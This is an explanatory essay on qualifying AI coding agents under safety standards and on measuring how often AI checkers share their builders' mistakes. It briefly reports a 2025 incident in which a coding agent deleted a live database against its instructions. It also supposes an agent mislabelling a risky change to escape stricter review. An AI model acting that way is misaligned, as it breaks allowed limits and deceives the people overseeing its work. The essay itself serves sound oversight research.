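ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, covers tools in clause 11 of Part 8. Engineers first assess a tool's impact by asking whether an error in it could introduce a safety-relevant fault into the product or keep an existing one from being found, as itemis' *Tool Qualification (ISO 26262)* explains. If neither is possible, the tool has impact level TI1; otherwise it has TI2.

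They then estimate how likely the development process is to prevent or detect the tool's errors. Siemens, which sells engineering software, lists the levels as TD1 for high confidence, TD2 for medium confidence and TD3 for everything else. Together, the two answers determine the tool confidence level (TCL). A TI1 tool is always TCL1, while a TI2 tool is TCL1, TCL2 or TCL3 depending on its detection level. A higher number means less reason for confidence, and only TCL2 and TCL3 tools need qualification.

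Semiconductor Engineering's *Demystifying EDA Support for ISO 26262 Tool Qualification* points out that a tool confidence level (TCL) applies to a particular use of a tool. A code generator might be at TCL1 in a project that tests its output thoroughly and at TCL3 in one that doesn't. A team can therefore reduce the need to qualify a tool by testing its output more thoroughly.

IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, has a simpler scheme with three classes of tool, which EL-Sayed (2024) describes in a presentation for an industry association. A T1 tool, such as a text editor, produces nothing that could contribute to the running software. A T2 tool, such as a static analyser, can fail to reveal a defect but can't create one. A T3 tool, such as a compiler, can introduce an error directly. A coding agent would be T2 if it wrote only the tests and T3 if it wrote the product's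 code.

EL-Sayed criticises the current second edition for not requiring an analysis of the risk from tool errors and for not scaling its requirements for T2 and T3 tools with the product's safety level. The draft third edition, as it stood in November 2024, would change both. For a code generator in the most safety-critical use, the required confidence level would be 4 if the team couldn't detect the tool's errors. It would fall to 3 if the team could detect them in data derived from the output. If the team could detect them in the output itself, the level would fall to 1, and this direct checking would replace most of the evidence otherwise needed about the tool.

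Engineers wrote these schemes when the usual tools were compilers and analysers. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence. Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), a technical report known as TR 5469, deals with AI directly, and the British standards body still listed it as current in August 2026. The Bureau of Indian Standards' edition (2024), which has identical text, classifies AI by how developers use it and how well they can assess it. Usage level B covers AI used only during development, for instance as an offline support tool. Level B1 applies if the function built with the AI can make automated decisions, and B2 applies if it can't.

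The other axis has three technology classes. Existing safety standards are enough to develop and review a Class I technology. Class II needs additional methods, which engineers can identify. For Class III, no adequate methods were known when TR 5469 appeared, even for AI used only in development. Coding agents run on deep learning models, which are more likely to fall into Class II or III. If a safety team can't argue that its agent belongs in Class II, TR 5469 therefore gives the team no recognised way to establish trust in it.

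### A coding agent as a tool in car development

Suppose a carmaker wants a coding agent to write the function that warns a driver of low brake pressure. The requirement is to show the warning "after two low readings". The engineers mean any two low readings during a journey, but the agent takes it to mean two in a row. If the pressure fluctuates, the warning may never appear.

Under ISO 26262, the team would go through these steps:

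1. **Describe the use.** The team records the agent's version, the instructions and files it receives, and what happens to its code afterwards.
2. **Judge the impact.** Wrong code could end up in the car, so the agent is at TI2.
3. **Judge the chance of detection.** In the team's first plan, the agent also writes the tests and a second instance reviews the change. Both might misread "two low readings" the same way. The team has no good basis for high or even medium confidence, so it chooses TD3.
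4. **Read off the level.** TI2 with TD3 gives TCL3, and the team must qualify the agent.
5. **Choose a qualification method.** The standard offers four: confidence from past use, evaluation of how the vendor developed the tool, validation of the tool by testing, and development of the tool to a safety standard.

Every method in the last step is hard to apply to the agent. Validation means testing a tool against a statement of what it should do. For a compiler, that statement is the definition of the programming language. The agent has no equivalent, because it accepts almost any request in ordinary words. The carmaker could write one, such as "turns each requirement into correct code", but to test the agent against it, somebody would have to establish what correct code is for each requirement, which is the work the carmaker hoped to avoid.

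The agent can also write two different programs in response to the same request, so a successful trial shows only that one attempt went well. This variation is also a difficulty under DO-330, because a plan for qualifying an aviation tool may have to cover how the team will ensure that the tool is deterministic.

Past use looks more promising because so many developers use coding agents. EL-Sayed gives the usual calculation for software with a record free of failures. If *t* is the hours of operation and *t*ₐ is the average time between failures that the team wants to demonstrate, its confidence is

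1 − e^(−*t*/*t*ₐ).

For the lowest of the four safety integrity levels in IEC 61508, EL-Sayed takes *t*ₐ as a million hours. Reaching 95% confidence then takes about 3 million hours without a failure, and 99% takes about 4.6 million. The next level up requires ten times as many hours. A thousand copies running day and night would take 125 days to reach 3 million hours, and coding agents make mistakes far too often to run that long without a single relevant error.

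A new model version would also undermine the record. IEC 61508 requires each new version of an offline support tool to be qualified. In aviation, the FAA circular calls for an impact analysis when the tool or its operational environment changes, and an agent's environment arguably includes its instructions and the documents it reads. The carmaker can freeze the version only as long as the vendor keeps it available. The two remaining methods depend on the vendor's development records, which a carmaker can't create after the fact.

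The practical choice is to return to the third step and improve detection. An engineer who hasn't seen the agent's code could confirm with the requirement's owner what "two low readings" means, then derive tests from the requirement. If the team can justify high confidence that these tests and its other checks will catch the agent's errors, the agent moves to TD1 and TCL1 and needs no qualification.

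*Generation and Verification* (2026), a paper on an AI assistant for automotive software, starts from the premise that developers in safety-critical work review each change, trace it to a requirement and check it against coding standards before they commit it. The assistant offers verification as a separate tool that developers can start themselves, since they can't rely on a check that the agent can skip.

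Checks need scrutiny too. If the carmaker lets an AI reviewer's verdict replace a human review, the reviewer becomes a tool that could let a fault go undetected. In aviation, an AI reviewer whose clean report justified dropping other tests would need to be qualified to TQL-4 for use on Level A or B software, and someone would have to describe all its functions. Nobody can do that for a general-purpose language model today. An AI reviewer can still be useful as an extra check on such software, because the required checks remain in place.

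### Ghanem's criteria for individual changes

Tool standards classify a tool in a particular use, but a team with a coding agent has to decide what to do with each change. Ghanem proposes a way to do this for the building, defending and testing of software, with five criteria for how far an action may go without a person:

- **Consequence** is the severity of the harm if the action is wrong.
- **Reversibility** is whether, and how quickly, somebody can undo it.
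- **Time-criticality** is high when the decision can't wait for a competent person's review.
- **Verifiability** depends on whether a source of correct answers exists that is independent of the acting model. Fixed-rule tools and formal proofs score highest. A reviewer from the builder's own model family adds nothing, however many copies the team runs.
- **Adversarial exposure** is high if an attacker could shape the inputs, or if the action affects training data, model weights, detection thresholds or the checker itself.

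Ghanem considers reversibility the most important factor and illustrates it with a 2025 incident in which a coding agent deleted a company's live database, although its instructions prohibited changes. A snapshot preserved the data. The vendor then automated the separation of development and production data, improved its tools for undoing changes and added a planning-only mode. All three measures limit the damage an agent can do when it ignores an instruction.

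The criteria set the highest level of autonomy allowed. At L0, a person does the work and the machine at most supplies information. The table summarises the other levels and the decisions that always stay with people.

| Level | Who does what | When it is the limit |
|---|---|---|
| L1, advisory | AI proposes; a person decides and acts | Verifiability is low, and consequence or exposure is high |
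| L2, approved | AI prepares the action; a person approves each one | Consequence is high or reversal is hard, and there is time for review |
| L3, bounded | AI acts within limits set in advance; a person can stop it and audits a sample | There is no time for review, and reversibility or verifiability is high; or all the L4 conditions hold except one |
| L4, full | AI acts; people learn of it afterwards, if at all | Reversal is quick and automatic, consequence and exposure are low, and verifiability is high |
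| Governance | A named owner decides; AI may draft | The action changes a specification or an AI's limits, replaces a model, disables a control or accepts a remaining risk |

At L2, the reviewer must form a view before seeing the machine's recommendation. The owner in the last row must also be independent of the team that builds or operates the models, in the organisational sense of IEEE 1012. Ghanem lets that owner define "high" and "low", so two companies could follow the same rule and decide differently about the same change. Ghanem reports no trial of the scheme.

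### Three changes to the refund assistant

A coding agent finds a stray apostrophe in the shop's confirmation message, "Your refund is on it's way", and removes it. A mistake would do little harm, and the shop could restore the old text immediately. A simple program can confirm that the change affects only that message, and an attacker has nothing to gain from it. The fix qualifies for L4 because none of these factors requires a person.

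A small edit can still change policy. If the agent replaced "30 days of receipt" with "30 days of purchase" in the assistant's instructions, changing that one word would take away some customers' right to a refund. That decision belongs to the head of customer service, so the shop should limit the automatic route to text that can't affect what the assistant promises or decides.

For the second change, the shop wants to raise the limit on refunds the assistant can pay without asking staff from €100 to €500. This involves two decisions. One is the new limit, which Ghanem never lets a machine decide. Because the limit defines how far the assistant may act alone, an accountable person has to choose the figure and record the choice.

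Once the owner has approved the €500 limit, a coding agent can prepare the change. A mistake would be serious and hard to reverse, because the shop may never recover money paid to a fraudster. Exposure is also high, since anyone can send the assistant a refund request. The change is easy to verify, because a fixed test can try €499.99, €500 and €500.01 and check that ten smaller refunds on one order don't bypass the limit. There is no hurry, so the change belongs at L2, and a person reviews it before it goes live. Without an independent test of the limit, the ceiling would drop to L1.

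Lowering the limit can be handled differently, because waiting for a reviewer costs money if fraudulent requests arrive by the hundred at three in the morning. The owner could give a monitoring program advance permission to cut the limit to zero for two hours. Honest customers would wait a little longer, but staff could pay them the next day. This is L3, because a person sets the boundaries and the machine acts within them.

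The third change is to the program that grades the assistant's conversations. The agent reports that the program crashes on long conversations and proposes a repair. Unlike the payment change, the repair can't send anyone's money to the wrong place, but a faulty grader can make every later version of the assistant look better than it is. The shop can restore the old program in a minute, but it may already have released three versions based on wrong scores.

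Ghanem's definition of exposure covers this case because the change affects the checker. A repair that doesn't change the grading rules can go ahead at L2 if the shop has independent evidence. The shop could run the old and new programs on conversations that staff have graded by hand, including some long ones, and have a person look at every grade that changed. Without hand-graded conversations, the agent should only advise. Adopting a new grading guide or switching to a different judge model is a governance decision, even if only one line of code changes.

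The change to the grader needs stricter control than its direct effect on customers would suggest. A team that sorted changes only by the immediate harm they could do would probably let it through with the spelling fix.

### Speed

Many developers would object that rules like these are too slow for AI products. Aircraft software can go years between approved versions, whereas a team with coding agents may merge hundreds of changes in a day. Requiring a person to approve each one wastes the agents' speed, makes security fixes wait while attackers exploit the flaws, and lets competitors with lighter rules release first.

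Ghanem accepts much of this. Approving every action at high volume can make oversight worse, because people stop looking closely at a system that is usually right. Parasuraman and Manzey, whom Ghanem cites, found this in both experts and novices, and training did little to prevent it. Ghanem proposes widening the limits within which AI may act and auditing a sample, so that people have time for the changes that need them. For example, ordinary code with no security-sensitive function can merge at L3 if it passes fixed tests and a review by a sufficiently different model, and if the team can easily undo the merge. Ghanem predicts that this would catch more errors than approving each change, but presents the prediction as a hypothesis that still needs experimental testing.

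Some companies already scale their checks in a similar way. GitLab, which sells software for managing code, recommends using fixed rules to handle formatting, type errors and many security issues as the code is written, then matching the depth of later review to the risk. It describes an infrastructure company that gives small changes a light review and sends large or security-sensitive ones to a full set of specialised AI reviewers, though people can override the system. The company acknowledges that its AI reviewers remain weaker on architecture, effects across systems and subtle timing bugs. The example shows that a company can use tiered review in daily work, but GitLab gives no defect rates, so it is unclear how many errors the review misses.

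Tiered checking resolves the objection for most changes, though some delay remains. The payment change will wait for a reviewer, perhaps until the next morning, which is reasonable because it could lose the shop money it can't recover.

The arrangement also depends on putting each change in the right tier. If the coding agent labels its own work, it can call a change to the refund policy a wording fix, either by mistake or because the lighter route finishes the task sooner. The shop can prevent this with a fixed rule based on the files a change touches, which the agent must not be able to edit. Any change to the payment, policy or grading folders takes the stricter route, however the agent describes it. If a change mixes a spelling correction with an edit to the payment code, the whole change takes the stricter route, which gives the agent's operators a reason to keep changes small.

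## Measuring whether the builder and the checker make the same mistakes

An AI reviewer that catches seven out of eight errors on a standard test may catch fewer than one in three of the errors in its own builder's work. A team can measure this difference with a calculation that Eckhardt and Lee published in 1985 for programs written by separate human teams. Ghanem adapts it to a builder and a checker.

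### The escape formula

A case is one piece of work, such as a refund request for an assistant to decide or a function for a coding agent to write. Let x be a case drawn at random from those the product will handle. Let b(x) be the chance that the builder makes an error on x, and t(x) the chance that the checker misses the error if the builder makes one. An error escapes when the builder makes it and the checker misses it.

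On any one case, the chance of an escape is b(x) × t(x), provided that nothing except the case itself links the two. The escape rate for the product is the average of this over all cases, written E[bt]. It is tempting to multiply the two average rates instead, E[b] × E[t], but that gives a different number. The difference between them is the covariance, so

P(escape) = E[b]E[t] + Cov(b, t).

E[b] is the builder's overall error rate. E[t] is the checker's miss rate averaged equally over all cases, including those the builder tends to get right. Cov(b, t) is positive when the checker is more likely to miss errors on the cases where the builder is more likely to make them, and negative when the checker is less likely to miss errors on those cases. It is zero when the two chances are unrelated, or when either is the same for every case.

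If the checker has read the builder's notes, the proviso no longer holds, because the checker can pick up the builder's misreading of that case. The true escape rate will then usually be higher than the formula gives.

### A worked example

Suppose the shop's refund assistant handles 10,000 requests. For 9,000 ordinary requests, the builder's code gets 1% wrong, and the checker misses 5% of those errors. The other 1,000 are hard, perhaps because the parcel came late and the answer depends on what "receipt" means. The code gets half of these wrong, and the checker misses 80% of the errors.

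| | Requests | Builder's errors | Errors the checker misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 9,000 | 90 | 4.5 |
| Hard | 1,000 | 500 | 400 |
| All | 10,000 | 590 | 404.5 |

The builder's error rate is 5.9%. The checker's average miss rate is 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 80%, or 12.5%. Multiplying the two predicts that 0.7% of requests, or about 74, will end in an undetected error. The true figure is 4.0%, about 5.5 times as high. The difference of 3.3 percentage points is the covariance.

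The checker's miss rate therefore depends on which errors it is given. If errors were spread evenly over all 10,000 requests, the checker would miss 12.5% of them. But it misses 69% of the builder's errors, because 85% of those are on the hard requests.

The average miss rate is also a poor guide to where the shop should focus. If an engineer eliminated every miss on ordinary requests, the average would drop from 12.5% to 8%, but the escape rate would still be 4.0%. Halving the misses on hard requests would lower the average only to 8.5% but cut the escape rate to 2.0%.

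A checker whose weaknesses differ from the builder's could let through fewer errors than independence predicts. Littlewood and Miller proved that this is possible for deliberately varied development methods. For example, a checker that misses 13.3% of errors on ordinary requests and 5% on hard ones would still have an average miss rate of 12.5% across requests, but fewer than 0.4% of requests would end with an undetected error.

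### Running the same check again

If one run of the checker misses too many errors, the shop might run it five times and accept an answer only if all five runs approve it. Suppose the verdict varies at random from run to run. An error on a hard request still has a 0.8⁵, or 33%, chance of passing all five, so about 164 of the builder's 590 errors get through. Someone who assumed the runs were independent, each with a 12.5% miss rate, would expect almost none to get through.

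Han (2026), in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, analyzes the general case, where the checker's chance of missing an error can vary in any way from one error to the next. Each pass leaves behind the errors that fool the checker most easily, so the next pass removes a smaller share. In one of Han's calculations, half the answers are initially right, the checker misses 30% of errors on average, and its verdicts on the same wrong answer have a correlation of 0.3. After five passes, 4.7% of the accepted answers are still wrong. If the verdicts were independent, the figure would be 0.24%.

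Errors that the checker never catches limit how far checking can reduce the share of accepted answers that are wrong. If half the answers are right at the start and the checker can't detect a tenth of the errors, about 9% of accepted answers stay wrong however many passes the team adds. Extra passes can increase that share if the checker also rejects correct answers, since it may remove those faster than the remaining errors.

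Han tested the theory only on synthetic data, and the theory uses one number per error to represent everything the runs share. Real checkers show a similar limit, though. Han cites a 2026 study by Kohli in which nine frontier models from seven families acted as judges and together supplied about as much information as two independent votes.

### Measuring the coincident-failure ratio

Nobody knows b(x) and t(x) for every case, but a team can estimate what their covariance does. Ghanem's measure is the coincident-failure ratio,

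ρ = miss rate on the builder's own errors ÷ miss rate on errors seeded independently.

This equals the observed escape rate divided by the rate expected under independence. A value of 1 means the checker does no worse on the builder's errors than on anyone else's. In the refund example, it is 69% ÷ 12.5%, or about 5.5.

The shop could measure it as follows:

1. **Choose the fault types.** The shop treats errors about dates, amounts and access separately, because a checker may be independent of the builder on one type and not on another. It also includes correct work, so that a checker that rejects everything doesn't look perfect.
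2. **Find the builder's own errors.** Staff take a random sample of the builder's work and establish the right answers without help from the builder or the checker. The sample must include work the checker approved, since that is where any escapes are. At an error rate of 5.9%, finding 100 errors takes about 1,700 cases.
3. **Seed faults from a separate source.** Engineers can write them, copy them from past incidents or use a program that alters code by fixed rules. A model from the builder's family is a poor source, because it may produce the errors the builder would have made anyway.
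4. **Run the checker on both sets in the same format.** Presentation can change the result. Han cites an experiment by Tsui in which 14 open models left an average of 64.5% of their own errors standing, although they caught the same errors when these came from outside.
5. **Calculate the ratio and its uncertainty** for each fault type.
6. **Repeat after every change** of model, vendor or fine-tuning in either role. Ghanem also advises teams to keep the test cases confidential and rotate them, because anyone who learns them can optimise against them.

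For the uncertainty, suppose the checker misses m₁ of n₁ builder's errors and m₂ of n₂ seeded ones. The standard error of the logarithm of ρ is approximately

s = √(1/m₁ − 1/n₁ + 1/m₂ − 1/n₂),

and the 95% interval runs from ρ ÷ e^(1.96s) to ρ × e^(1.96s). If the checker misses 69 of 100 builder's errors and 25 of 200 seeded ones, ρ is 5.5 and the interval is 3.7 to 8.1. If a smaller trial finds 7 misses in 10 and 3 in 24, the ratio comes out almost the same, at 5.6, but the interval stretches from 1.8 to 17. The approximation is itself rough with so few errors. The small trial is reasonable evidence that the checker does worse on the builder's errors, but it says little about how much worse.

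A high ratio can have more than one cause. For example, the seeded faults may be too easy to catch. *Bounded Loops* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) used seeded faults to find and repair weaknesses in a set of automatic checks until none of 209 such faults got through. It then froze the checks and introduced a new family of faults, 23.3% of which got through. A team that had tuned its checker on its own seeded faults would record a very low miss rate on them, which would make ρ too high.

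The builder's errors may also fall on cases that are hard for any checker. The shop can test this by giving the same two sets of errors to a checker from an unrelated model family. If that checker's ratio is also near 5, the difficulty of the cases explains most of the result, and switching models will help little. If it is near 1.5, the similarity between the builder and the original checker is a more likely explanation.

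The ratio also has a ceiling, because no checker can miss more than 100% of the builder's errors. A checker that misses 12.5% of seeded faults can't have a ratio above 8, and one that misses 40% can't have a ratio above 2.5. The weaker checker may therefore have the lower ratio, so a team should report both miss rates with the ratio. Ghanem leaves the product's accountable owner to decide what ratio is acceptable and reports no measured ratios.

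### Programs written to one specification

Most of the experimental evidence compares builders with one another, which the escape formula covers as a special case. If two programs come from the same population of builders, the chance that both fail on a random input is E[b²], which equals E[b]² plus the variance of b. Unless every input is equally hard, that variance is positive, and the programs fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent. A team can check a program by having a second agent write its own version and comparing the outputs, but this misses errors when both versions give the same wrong answer.

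*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated Knight and Leveson's 1986 experiment with coding agents in place of students. In the original, 27 students at two universities, working without contact, each wrote a program that decides from radar points whether to authorise the launch of an interceptor. Every program had to pass 200 random tests. The researchers then ran the programs on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a reference program. A later analysis traced most of the failures shared by the students' programs to a few kinds of mistake, mainly in geometric calculations.

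Ron and colleagues gave the same specification to five coding-agent systems running 23 models, and asked each model to write the program in Python, Rust and Pascal. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed all 200 tests, and 27 of those then handled all million inputs correctly. Two or more of the other 21 failed together on 429 inputs, compared with the 115 expected from their individual failure rates if the programs failed independently. Among the Rust programs alone, two or more failed together on 419 inputs, compared with an expected 5.

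Changing the tool or the language often did not change which inputs a program failed on. In 158 pairs of programs from different agent systems, both programs failed at least once, and in 87 of those pairs they failed on exactly the same inputs. The main cause was a geometry error. Two of the conditions test whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, and many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three, even though a smaller circle contains the points when they form a long, flat triangle. The specification was clear on this point. It was ambiguous about angles, which caused some other failures, so a clearer specification would have prevented only some of the shared errors.

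The researchers also combined the programs into every group of three and took each group's majority answer. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group, and 68% of the groups never failed, compared with 56% of single programs. Ron and colleagues present this as strong evidence that using several agent-written versions is worthwhile.

The averages overstate the benefit most teams would see. One program failed on 10,469 inputs, and without it the average for single programs would fall to about 173. Voting works well against a program like that, but it can't help when two of the three programs share a fault. The worst groups still failed on 419 inputs, about as many as the typical faulty program. The experiment also covers only one specification, with one attempt for each combination of agent, model and language.

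*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) covered far more tasks. Twelve models wrote programs for 224 programming-contest problems in five languages. After removing programs that failed three basic tests, the researchers compared the rest in pairs. On average, 66% of the pairs for a problem failed on the same ordinary tests significantly more often than chance predicts. For edge cases, such as the largest permitted input, the figure was 72%.

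Voting again helped less than it would have if the programs had failed independently. The share of problems solved completely rose from 88% with one program to 90% with three and 91% with five, which is 43% and 44% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed. When all the programs came from the same model, voting achieved only 27% and 24% of that improvement. Changing the prompt made little difference, even when it asked for unconventional solutions, so prompting a second agent to take a different approach is a weak substitute for using a different model.

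The choice of partner mattered more. Groups that combined GPT-OSS with Gemini 2.0 Flash, the pair whose failures were least alike, captured 59% of the possible gain with three programs and 69% with five. But no combination beat the best single model, GPT-OSS, which solved 98% of its problems alone, while the most reliable pairing reached 97%. A team considering several models should therefore first measure how well its best one does alone.

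Nogueira and colleagues also read about 650 faulty programs by hand and found that programs can fail different tests because of the same mistake. For one problem, 34 partly correct programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most of them relied on totals when the answer depended on how values were arranged on a grid. A team that compared only which tests failed would have overestimated how diverse these programs were.

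Contest problems are small and precisely worded, and the twelve models did not include the largest available. The baseline also assumes that tests within each group are equally hard, so part of the measured overlap comes from difficult tests rather than similarity between models. Whatever the cause of the overlap, a team that relies on a vote will still miss the shared failures.

The pattern also appears outside code. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, a benchmark of legal questions published in October 2026, reports that when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model scored 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of the questions, but the majority often outvoted it.

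### Two instances of one model

Many teams use the same model as builder and checker, with a different prompt for each. Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) tested how independent this makes the two in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*. They fixed their hypotheses and methods in advance and ran 6,000 tasks for each of three pairings. The tasks included order arithmetic, applying a refund policy and screening transactions. Ordinary code scored the results, so there was no AI judge to introduce errors.

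The first agent always ran on Mistral Small, a 24-billion-parameter model, and handed its work to a second agent. When both ran on that model, the first failed on 39.4% of tasks and the second on 37.2%. If their failures were independent, both would have failed on 14.6% of tasks, but both failed on 36.3%. The ratio of about 2.5 is almost the highest possible with failure rates this high, although it is lower than the 5.5 in the refund example.

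The researchers then replaced the second agent. The table gives two measures of how closely the agents' failures matched. The odds ratio is the odds that the second agent fails when the first has failed, divided by the odds that it fails when the first has succeeded. A value of 1 would mean no association.

| Second agent | Share of tasks with any failure on which both failed | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|
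| Same model | 90% | 784 |
| Smaller model from the same vendor | 74% | 131 |
| Model from another vendor | 79% | 107 |

Changing the model weakened the association considerably, but it remained strong. Changing the vendor as well brought no reliable further improvement, although Bhardwaj and colleagues had predicted one. The share of shared failures and the odds ratio rank the vendors differently. The smaller model from the same vendor failed on 51% of tasks, often alone, which lowers the share of shared failures without making its errors less related to the first agent's. The odds ratio is less sensitive to this, and the gap between 131 and 107 is within the margin of error. The result fits Ghanem's prediction that a vendor's name is a poor guide to independence, though it rests on only one substitute model of each kind.

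A handoff could produce shared failures by itself, because the second agent starts from the first one's output. Bhardwaj and colleagues also tested agents that worked on the same task without seeing each other's output. Their failures still coincided far more often than they would by chance, and pairs running the same model again had the most similar failures, so inherited mistakes can't fully explain the overlap.

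The main comparison used small models with short outputs, and frontier models may behave differently. The second agent also did its own task instead of reviewing the first agent's work. A model might catch a mistake in review that it would have made itself, so these figures don't measure how often a reviewer misses mistakes.

### Do more capable models make more similar mistakes?

Models make fewer errors as they improve, but a team that uses one model to check another also needs to know whether the remaining errors become more alike. Raw agreement doesn't measure this, because two models that are nearly always right will nearly always agree.

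Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, designed a measure called CAPA (chance adjusted probabilistic agreement) to correct for that. It is

κ = (c_obs − c_exp) ÷ (1 − c_exp),

where c_obs is how often the two models give the same answer and c_exp is how often they would do so if they were independent but just as accurate as they are. For multiple-choice questions with n options, c_exp is the chance that both are right plus the chance that both are wrong and happen to pick the same wrong option:

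c_exp = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) ÷ (n − 1).

Suppose two models each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly. Independent models would agree on 0.64 + 0.04 ÷ 3, or 65.3%, of the questions. If these two agree on 75%, κ is the extra agreement divided by the most extra agreement possible, 0.097 ÷ 0.347, or about 0.28. Zero would mean they agree as often as independent models, and 1 is the maximum. The full measure uses the probability each model assigns to every option, so two models that narrowly prefer different answers count as partly agreeing.

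Using CAPA, Goel and colleagues found that the mistakes of popular frontier models became more similar as the models became more capable. They also found that AI judges give higher scores to models similar to themselves. If the trend in mistakes continues, a team that upgrades both builder and checker may make each more accurate but lose some of the benefit of having a separate checker.

A 2026 experiment by Nogueira and colleagues suggests the opposite. The stronger models' failures were less similar to those of other models, while the weaker models failed in similar ways, apparently because they all made simple errors that the stronger ones avoided. On a scale where zero means that failures are independent, the overlap was 0.80 between GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash and 2.40 between the two weak models whose failures were most alike. Programs written by the same strong model still tended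 to fail together.

The two results don't strictly contradict each other, because one concerns answers to multiple-choice questions and the other concerns which tests a program fails. Twelve models are also too few to establish a general trend. But it isn't safe to assume for code that better models make more similar mistakes. A team that upgrades a model should measure the builder and checker again instead of relying on a trend in either direction.

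### The objection that people share blind spots too

Knight and Leveson found that human programmers make correlated errors. Programmers learn from the same textbooks and get the same geometry problems wrong. This might seem to weaken the case for human checkers, because if shared training rules out an AI reviewer, it could rule out a human one too.

Ghanem replies that the formula concerns the covariance between the builder and the checker, not whether human reviewers resemble one another. Two human reviewers might miss exactly the same things and still catch most of what a model gets wrong. People and models learn from different material in different ways, so Ghanem expects their errors to overlap less than those of two related models. As evidence, Ghanem cites studies of altered images that reliably fool image classifiers but affect people only under severe time pressure, and much less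 even then.

This is a reasonable expectation, but misjudging an altered picture is very different from missing a fault in a refund policy. Some causes of error also affect both people and models. An ambiguous sentence or a difficult calculation can mislead either, so a person's ratio could be well above 1. The only way to find out is to give human reviewers the same two sets of errors as the AI checker, and Ghanem accepts that a person's independence needs measuring like any other checker's.

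Ghanem has only indirect evidence that people judge less independently when they see the model's verdict first. In an experiment by Perry and colleagues, people with an AI assistant wrote less secure code than those without one and were more likely to believe their code was secure. A team could test the effect directly by randomly varying whether reviewers see the model's verdict before or after recording their own, then comparing the ratios.

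### Building, reviewing and testing at once

For a development team, Ghanem's untested hypothesis about failure across all three roles would mean that one model family introduces a fault, misses it in review and fails to write a test that exposes it. In the refund example, suppose the shop adds an AI tester that misses errors at the same rates as the reviewer, 5% on ordinary requests and 80% on hard ones. The escape rate falls only from 4.0% to 3.2%, because most of the errors that reach the tester are on hard requests. If the three roles failed independently, it would fall to 0.09%.

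Measuring each pair of roles separately wouldn't be enough to test the hypothesis. Bhardwaj and colleagues construct two sets of three components. In both sets, each component succeeds 60% of the time and every pair succeeds together equally often. But all three succeed together 39% of the time in one set and 33% in the other, so no amount of data on single components and pairs could distinguish the sets.

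In their data from four agents running the same model, a fuller record gave a tighter estimate of how often all four succeeded on the same task. The individual and pairwise results alone were compatible with a rate between 50.8% and 55.7%. Adding the results for every group of three narrowed the range to between 52.7% and 53.4%, before allowing for sampling error.

A team that wants to measure its own pipeline should therefore record together, for each case, whether the builder made an error, whether the reviewer caught it and whether any test failed because of it. The reviewer and the tester both need to examine every sampled case, including those the other has already rejected. Normally a change rejected in review goes back to the builder before the tests run, so the ordinary logs can't show whether the tester would have caught the same error.

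## Writing the tests without seeing the code

If a checker repeats the builder's mistakes, a team can try to keep those mistakes out of the tests in the first place. Suppose the shop's coding agent misreads "receipt" as before and counts the 30 days from the order date. It writes this function and a test for it:

```python
from datetime import date

def can_refund(ordered, delivered, requested):
    return (requested - ordered).days <= 30

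def test_refuses_late_request():
    assert not can_refund(
        ordered=date(2026, 3, 1),
        delivered=date(2026, 3, 10),
        requested=date(2026, 4, 5),
    )
```

The shop owes this customer a refund, because she asked for it only 26 days after the parcel arrived. The function rejects her request, and the test passes because it checks for a rejection. Someone who knew that the 30 days start at delivery would have written the same test without the word `not`, and it would have failed immediately.

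The agent might have misread the policy again when it wrote this test, or it might have read its own function and copied what the function does into the expected result. Hiding the code from whoever writes the tests prevents the copying, but not another misreading.

### How much seeing the code matters

In *On the risk of coding before testing*, Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026) measured how much damage the copying does. They asked language models to solve tasks from three public collections of Python problems, ten times per task, and kept the solutions that ran but gave wrong answers. After dropping those that failed more than half of the collection's own tests, they chose the solution for each task that failed the fewest tests, so that the remaining faults were hard to find.

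Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek V4 Flash, GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-5 mini and Llama 3.3 70B then wrote tests for these faulty programs. A test counted as detecting a fault only if it failed on the faulty program and passed on a correct one. Tests written in a fresh session from the task description alone detected 25% of the faults, compared with about 14% for tests written in the same conversation as the faulty code.

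The gap was statistically significant for every model, ranging from 7.9 percentage points for Llama to 17.7 for GPT-4.1 mini. The paper gives the average as 11.7 points, although its figures for the five models average 12.7. It reports no standardised effect sizes, so the difference in points is the best measure of how much the order matters.

A new session doesn't help if it includes the code. In another comparison, every model started fresh but received both the description and the faulty code. Detection fell by 13.2 points on average, about as much as in the shared conversation. It was barely worse when the models received only the code, which suggests that models given the code make little use of the description. Asking the model to summarise the code first, reason step by step or question its own tests didn't close the gap.

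The size of the test suites doesn't explain the result. Claude Haiku wrote almost twice as many tests when told to question its own work, yet those tests detected fewer faults than the ones it wrote from the description alone. The expected results in the tests are a more likely cause. Konstantinou and colleagues also counted how often a test checked an output that the fault had changed, regardless of the answer the test expected. Tests written from the description often checked such outputs least, but they detected the most faults. Tests written with the code in view apparently reached the error but recorded the wrong output as correct, as in the refund example. The researchers didn't check the expected results directly, so this remains an inference.

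The tasks were small, and none of the five models was its vendor's most capable. Every program was faulty by design, so the experiment shows what happens when the code is wrong but doesn't measure how often it is wrong. Writing tests from the description was the better method, but it still missed three in four faults, so it is only a starting point.

### The procedure

Sion and April propose writing the first set of tests without seeing the code, then using the code later. Applied to the refund assistant, with some practical details added, their process has five steps.

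1. Settle the specification. The checker lists every phrase that has more than one reasonable meaning, and the owner of the requirement chooses. "Within 30 days of receipt" becomes "no more than 30 calendar days after the carrier records delivery". If nobody can yet say what happens when an order arrives in two parcels, the question stays on the list, and the checker doesn't pick an answer.
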